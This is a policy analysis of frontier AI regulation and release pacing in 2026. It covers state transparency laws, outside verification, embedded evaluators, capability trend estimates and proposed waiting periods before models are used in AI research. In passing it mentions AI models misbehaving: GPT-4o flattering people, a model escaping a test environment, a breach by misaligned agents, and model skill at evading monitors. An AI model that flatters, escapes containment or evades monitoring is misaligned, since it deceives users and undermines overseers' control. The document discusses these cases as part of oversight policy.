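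*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency laws as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It also notes that they hold developers to their own safety commitments.

The second argument is only convincing if the commitments are clear. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. When a law enforces a company's own promises, the company with the most precise framework takes the greatest legal risk, which gives companies an incentive to be vague. New York's requirement for detail may reduce that incentive, particularly if the new office writes rules about what a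 framework must contain.

### Whether anyone verifies them

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part, but a developer can truthfully answer that none did. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

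The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, has published the most detailed answer to this criticism. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and the government checks what they report. The study calls the law "a critical first step" and aims mainly to guide how states carry it out. It says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

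That is a fair defence of the design, but the state has so far trusted more than it has verified. The study's contributors also have close ties to the field. One now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

Employees can provide some verification. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections are strong but don't cover contractors.

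California is also preparing for outside audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. One creates government-approved auditors that developers can choose to hire, and the other sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires an audit. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to handle mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting.

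California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin in 2027. New York's annual reports begin in 2028. Publishing the number of reports by company would reveal little to an attacker and would let outsiders see whether companies were using the reporting system.

### What counts as a substantial change

Besides the vague wording that Abraham and Bucknall criticise, the rules have another problem, which is that they focus more on the model than on the software around it. A developer that weakens a filter but leaves the weights alone could argue that it has not modified the model, even though users can now get more dangerous answers.

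SB 53 lets each developer define when a model has been substantially modified, but requires its framework to explain how it decides. The best argument for this is that a fixed number would soon go out of date, while outsiders can compare published criteria and criticise weak ones. The Code's test is better because it depends on whether the reasons for accepting the risk still hold, so it covers changes to a filter as well as to the weights. It still relies on the developer's honesty, and the result is hard to check when updates are unannounced.

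A developer could make its own definition much clearer by listing examples based on the triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose, such as a new tool that lets the model act on outside systems. Staff could then settle most cases without calling a lawyer.

### The effect on smaller companies

The California and New York laws place few duties on smaller firms, so the complaint that compliance slows them is fairly weak there. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under either law unless it also trains a frontier model. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish the short report and report critical incidents, and the main penalties don't apply to it. New York charges large developers for the cost of its new office.

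The complaint is stronger in the EU, where the computing power threshold is lower and there is no minimum revenue, although the Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. It is strongest in China, because a young company may have to pay its staff for months before it can open its product to the public. A large company can earn money from other products while it waits.

Exempting smaller developers also has a drawback. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". SB 53 has much the same weakness. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only lawmakers can change them.

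The number of different laws may trouble large companies more. Illinois has also enacted one, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Their common wording lets one system card satisfy several states, and a company can build its incident process around the shortest deadline. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it in Congress, so a developer planning a launch for early 2027 should prepare for New York's 72-hour deadline.

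## Judging whether review keeps pace, and what to do when it does not

A developer can meet every legal deadline and still launch a model based on old test results, because the deadlines set when a report is due, not how recent its tests must be. It can check whether its reviews are keeping pace by tracking five figures, all easy to collect.

| Figure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | Days from one launch to the next | 39, from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 |
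| Length of review | Working days that testers had a usable model | 3, for UK AISI with Opus 4.6 |
| Age of evidence | Days from the last run of a test to launch day | Over 400, if a launch in November 2026 relied on the 2025 biology trial |
| Share of findings on the released version | Findings from the exact version launched, divided by all findings | 0% of METR's findings on o3, which came from earlier checkpoints |
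| Time from fault to fix | Days from the fault's first appearance to a working repair | 34, for the reduced reasoning in Claude Code |

A developer could easily make these figures look better than they are. It can rerun its benchmarks the night before launch and report day-old evidence, even though the trial behind its main safety claim ended a year earlier. It should therefore give the age of each result the launch decision depended on. The share of findings that concern the released version can also mislead, because if 18 of 20 do, the other two may be the ones about weapons.

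Repair times need a fixed starting point, which should be the day of the incident. If the count starts when somebody discovers the fault, a company that is slow to notice its faults can still report short repair times. Such a count would leave out, for example, the seven months that Anthropic took to identify one of its own faults.

### Anthropic's releases in 2026

The table lists Anthropic's main releases of the year.

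| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | About 10 weeks, from Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations) | 7 April | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mid-April | About 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between mid-April and early June | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 |
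| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Around 22 September | About 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | 6 to 10 weeks |

Ten releases between 5 February and November came 30 to 33 days apart on average, depending on the exact date of the last release. Counting smaller releases would lower the average.

A four-week review just fits into the average interval between releases, but slow studies fall far behind. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took 237 days from its first session to publication, enough time for Anthropic to release seven more models at this rate.

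The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that human delays used to automatically leave time between releases for researchers to study a model and design better tests. Hammond also fitted a simple trend line to release dates, which predicted roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. Public releases are far below that rate, but Hammond expected companies to keep most of those models private.

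### How far models advance during a review

How much a delay matters depends on how fast models are improving. METR's late-2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. Over 28 days (0.92 months), the factor is 2^0.26, or about 1.2.

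| Delay | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 28 days (20 working days) | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 237 days (the biology trial) | 4.5 times |

In the 97 days before METR's October verdict on Anthropic's July models appeared, the frontier would have advanced by a factor of about 1.8.

The estimate comes mostly from software tasks and follows the best models from all developers, so it can't measure the risk of any one model or show that newer models are 1.8 times as dangerous. A cheap new model may be well behind the frontier. A model can also get worse in ways unrelated to long tasks, as GPT-4o did when it began to flatter people.

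Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate has proved more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of up to 10% would put growth over six months between 2.9 and 3.6 times. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

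A bigger problem is that the estimate may not hold for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

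The calculation is still good enough to set an expiry date for a safety argument. A developer could decide that any argument based on a model's limited ability lapses after one doubling, or 3.6 months, unless somebody repeats the tests on the newest model.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Repeating the tests only helps if the results can still distinguish between models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about this one model equals 13 months of frontier progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

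METR had too few very long tasks, and it had estimated, not measured, how long many of them take people. Kinniment and colleagues have since added harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. But the longest time horizon would grow tenfold in 12 months, so a test meant to last a year needs tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work.

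Tasks that require judgement are even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 have improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

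### Making reviews faster

That experiment also shows that automation can currently speed up only part of a review. AI can run tests, grade answers and read long records, but people still have to design most of the tests worth running. Automation works best in programming and mathematics, where models also improve fastest. In biology or mental health advice, an expert still has to judge whether an answer is good.

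Reusing evidence from a similar model saves more time, but small changes can add up. Suppose a developer accepts each new model if its rate of some fault is no more than 5% above its predecessor's. After ten releases the rate could be 63% higher, even though every model passed. The developer should compare each release with the last model that had a full review, and order another full review when the difference grows too large.

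The most ambitious way to speed up outside review is to put evaluators inside the company permanently. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares this with making computer chips, where measuring at every step shows which step went wrong while it can still be fixed, and testing only at the end of the line shows just that the chip failed. Taylor, who set up the federal body that became CAISI, thinks the government made a mistake in 2023 by not placing its evaluation staff inside and alongside the developers. The team lacked the money and access to do so.

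*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded Part 2, committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other developers. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

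Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outsiders monitoring the company will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They are to track three measures of the company's pace: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures would give outsiders some warning of a faster release schedule before the models appear.

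Embedding evaluators with the developer helps a release review mainly by letting it start earlier. Embedded evaluators don't spend the first days of an access window getting an account to work, and they can begin a slow test on a checkpoint months before launch. They can also see which version each result came from.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another difficulty, since Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for staff jobs, while evaluators on matching salaries would probably depend on funders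 with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed.

Karpf is right that an evaluator has little authority if the company can remove it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that such an evaluator can still be useful, but readers can't tell how many criticisms it softened to keep its place. A law could fix much of this by setting a minimum term for evaluators, paying them from a levy on developers, and making them wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they assessed. Amodei's November proposals would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which answers part of Karpf's objection, but leave most of the details open.

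### Making developers wait

If review can't be sped up, developers could delay releases. OpenAI considered a longer delay before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, because it feared that the launch would make other developers race, lower their safety standards and speed up AI development. It recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect this "acceleration risk". OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that they expected both a further six-month delay and a quieter launch to reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety work and did not wait another six. The card gives no figure for the size of the effect and calls the method experimental, so the forecast is weak evidence that delay works. The exercise does show that a developer can study the likely effects of a delay before a launch.

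By 2026, many people building AI models wanted at least the option of slowing down. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Dean W. Ball, who signed the letter, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who also signed, would use the time to develop better ways of reading models' internal workings, give independent auditors more money and practice, and investigate individual incidents.

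Amodei's position hardened over the year. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft and asked for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with government power to block a deployment. The September essay called for slower progress. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Since then, AI had begun speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

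The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes most of them at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

- Developers would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start to use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
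- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone used it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.
- The government could block training or deployment when a model reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

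Amodei calls the fourth of these a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones. It restricts internal research but not the public launch. If a developer finished training a model on 1 January 2027, it could sell the model on 15 January, but its researchers couldn't use it to improve the next one until some time between 2 March and 1 April.

The wait would therefore give a release review no extra time before launch. It would help with dangers that arise before release, because evaluators could spend two or three months studying a model before it shaped its successor. The wait could also be hard to enforce once the model was on sale. Amodei's wording seems broad enough to cover a rival that uses the model for its own AI research, but the seller may not know how its customers are using the model.

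Anthropic has started with a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that this period could get longer. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no particular incident prompted the decision.

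### How much time a wait would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. If all research stopped during each 60-day wait, the delay would be 360 days over six generations of models.

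Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, got broadly similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The two analyses share a forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the figures are uncertain.

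Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, the proposed wait would provide a few months of that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Anthropic was now offering to slow to 85 km/h.

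That is a fair criticism of 14 days as a way to slow the whole field, but the waits look more useful as extra time for testing. Fourteen days include ten working days, half of the EU Code's 20 but about three times what UK AISI had with Opus 4.6. The six-week delay includes 30. In Lifland's model, that delay slows dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but six weeks of work on security could still prevent another escape from a test environment. That depends on whether Anthropic uses the time for security work, which embedded evaluators could check.

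### Deciding which models are "much stronger"

A wait that applies only to much stronger models needs a way to measure strength. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it hasn't seen. For N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

and perplexity, another way to express it, is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

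Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

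In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI measured this on its own code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company by publishing its loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it, mainly that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the comparison for several models, using a general capability index on which higher is better.

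| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule based on loss alone would have treated o3 as almost the same model as GPT-4o and delayed GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was weaker than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their index rose from 130 to 140.

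Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The losses aren't comparable between companies either, because each measures them on its own code. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

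Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game the limit. A capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens zero probability. An auditor would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. They would still prefer such a limit to none, and think a third party could easily build a single test set to use for all companies.

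For Amodei's wait, it would make sense to treat a model as much stronger if it passed a threshold on any one of Kaplan's measures. If it had to pass the threshold on every measure, a developer could avoid the wait by keeping a single score low.

The rule also has to define the work it forbids. Using a new model to design a better training method clearly counts, and using it to answer customers' emails clearly doesn't, but using it to fix a fault in the computers that run the training is a borderline case. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss the same problem for limits on computing power. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. That preference also seems right for a wait of two or three months, since most harmless projects can continue with the previous model.

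### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping the rules to suit itself, Axios reported in December. Large developers can afford compulsory tests and embedded evaluators more easily than a new rival could.

The waiting period is a poor example of regulatory capture, though, because it would apply to companies pushing the frontier, while those behind them would be free to catch up. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stronger ones, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. An industry trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both of Amodei's positions and agrees with them.

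Karpf, writing from the other political direction, makes a related complaint that Amodei's proposals ask the government to make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has. He also expects Anthropic to revise its own promises when they become inconvenient. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but notes that it did not delay the company's plans to go public. He favours stronger public enforcement, including by the Federal Trade Commission.

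This argument is about who should set the pace, and a reader can accept it without rejecting the wait. Developers know things about their models that officials need to hear, but an elected legislature should decide how long the wait lasts, and an agency that developers don't fund or appoint should decide when it applies.

Others think a slowdown is unworkable. When Anthropic raised the idea in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that there was "zero chance" of one and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk and Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Neither has shown that his support would last through a costly delay, but Giansiracusa's prediction now looks less certain.

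Competition with China is a more serious difficulty. If American developers led by six months and a wait delayed them by four, they would lose two-thirds of their lead, assuming Chinese developers kept up their pace. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The November essay's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

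Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concern. If making advanced AI safe takes many years, no American lead is long enough, so the slowdown has to include China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. According to Amodei, the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
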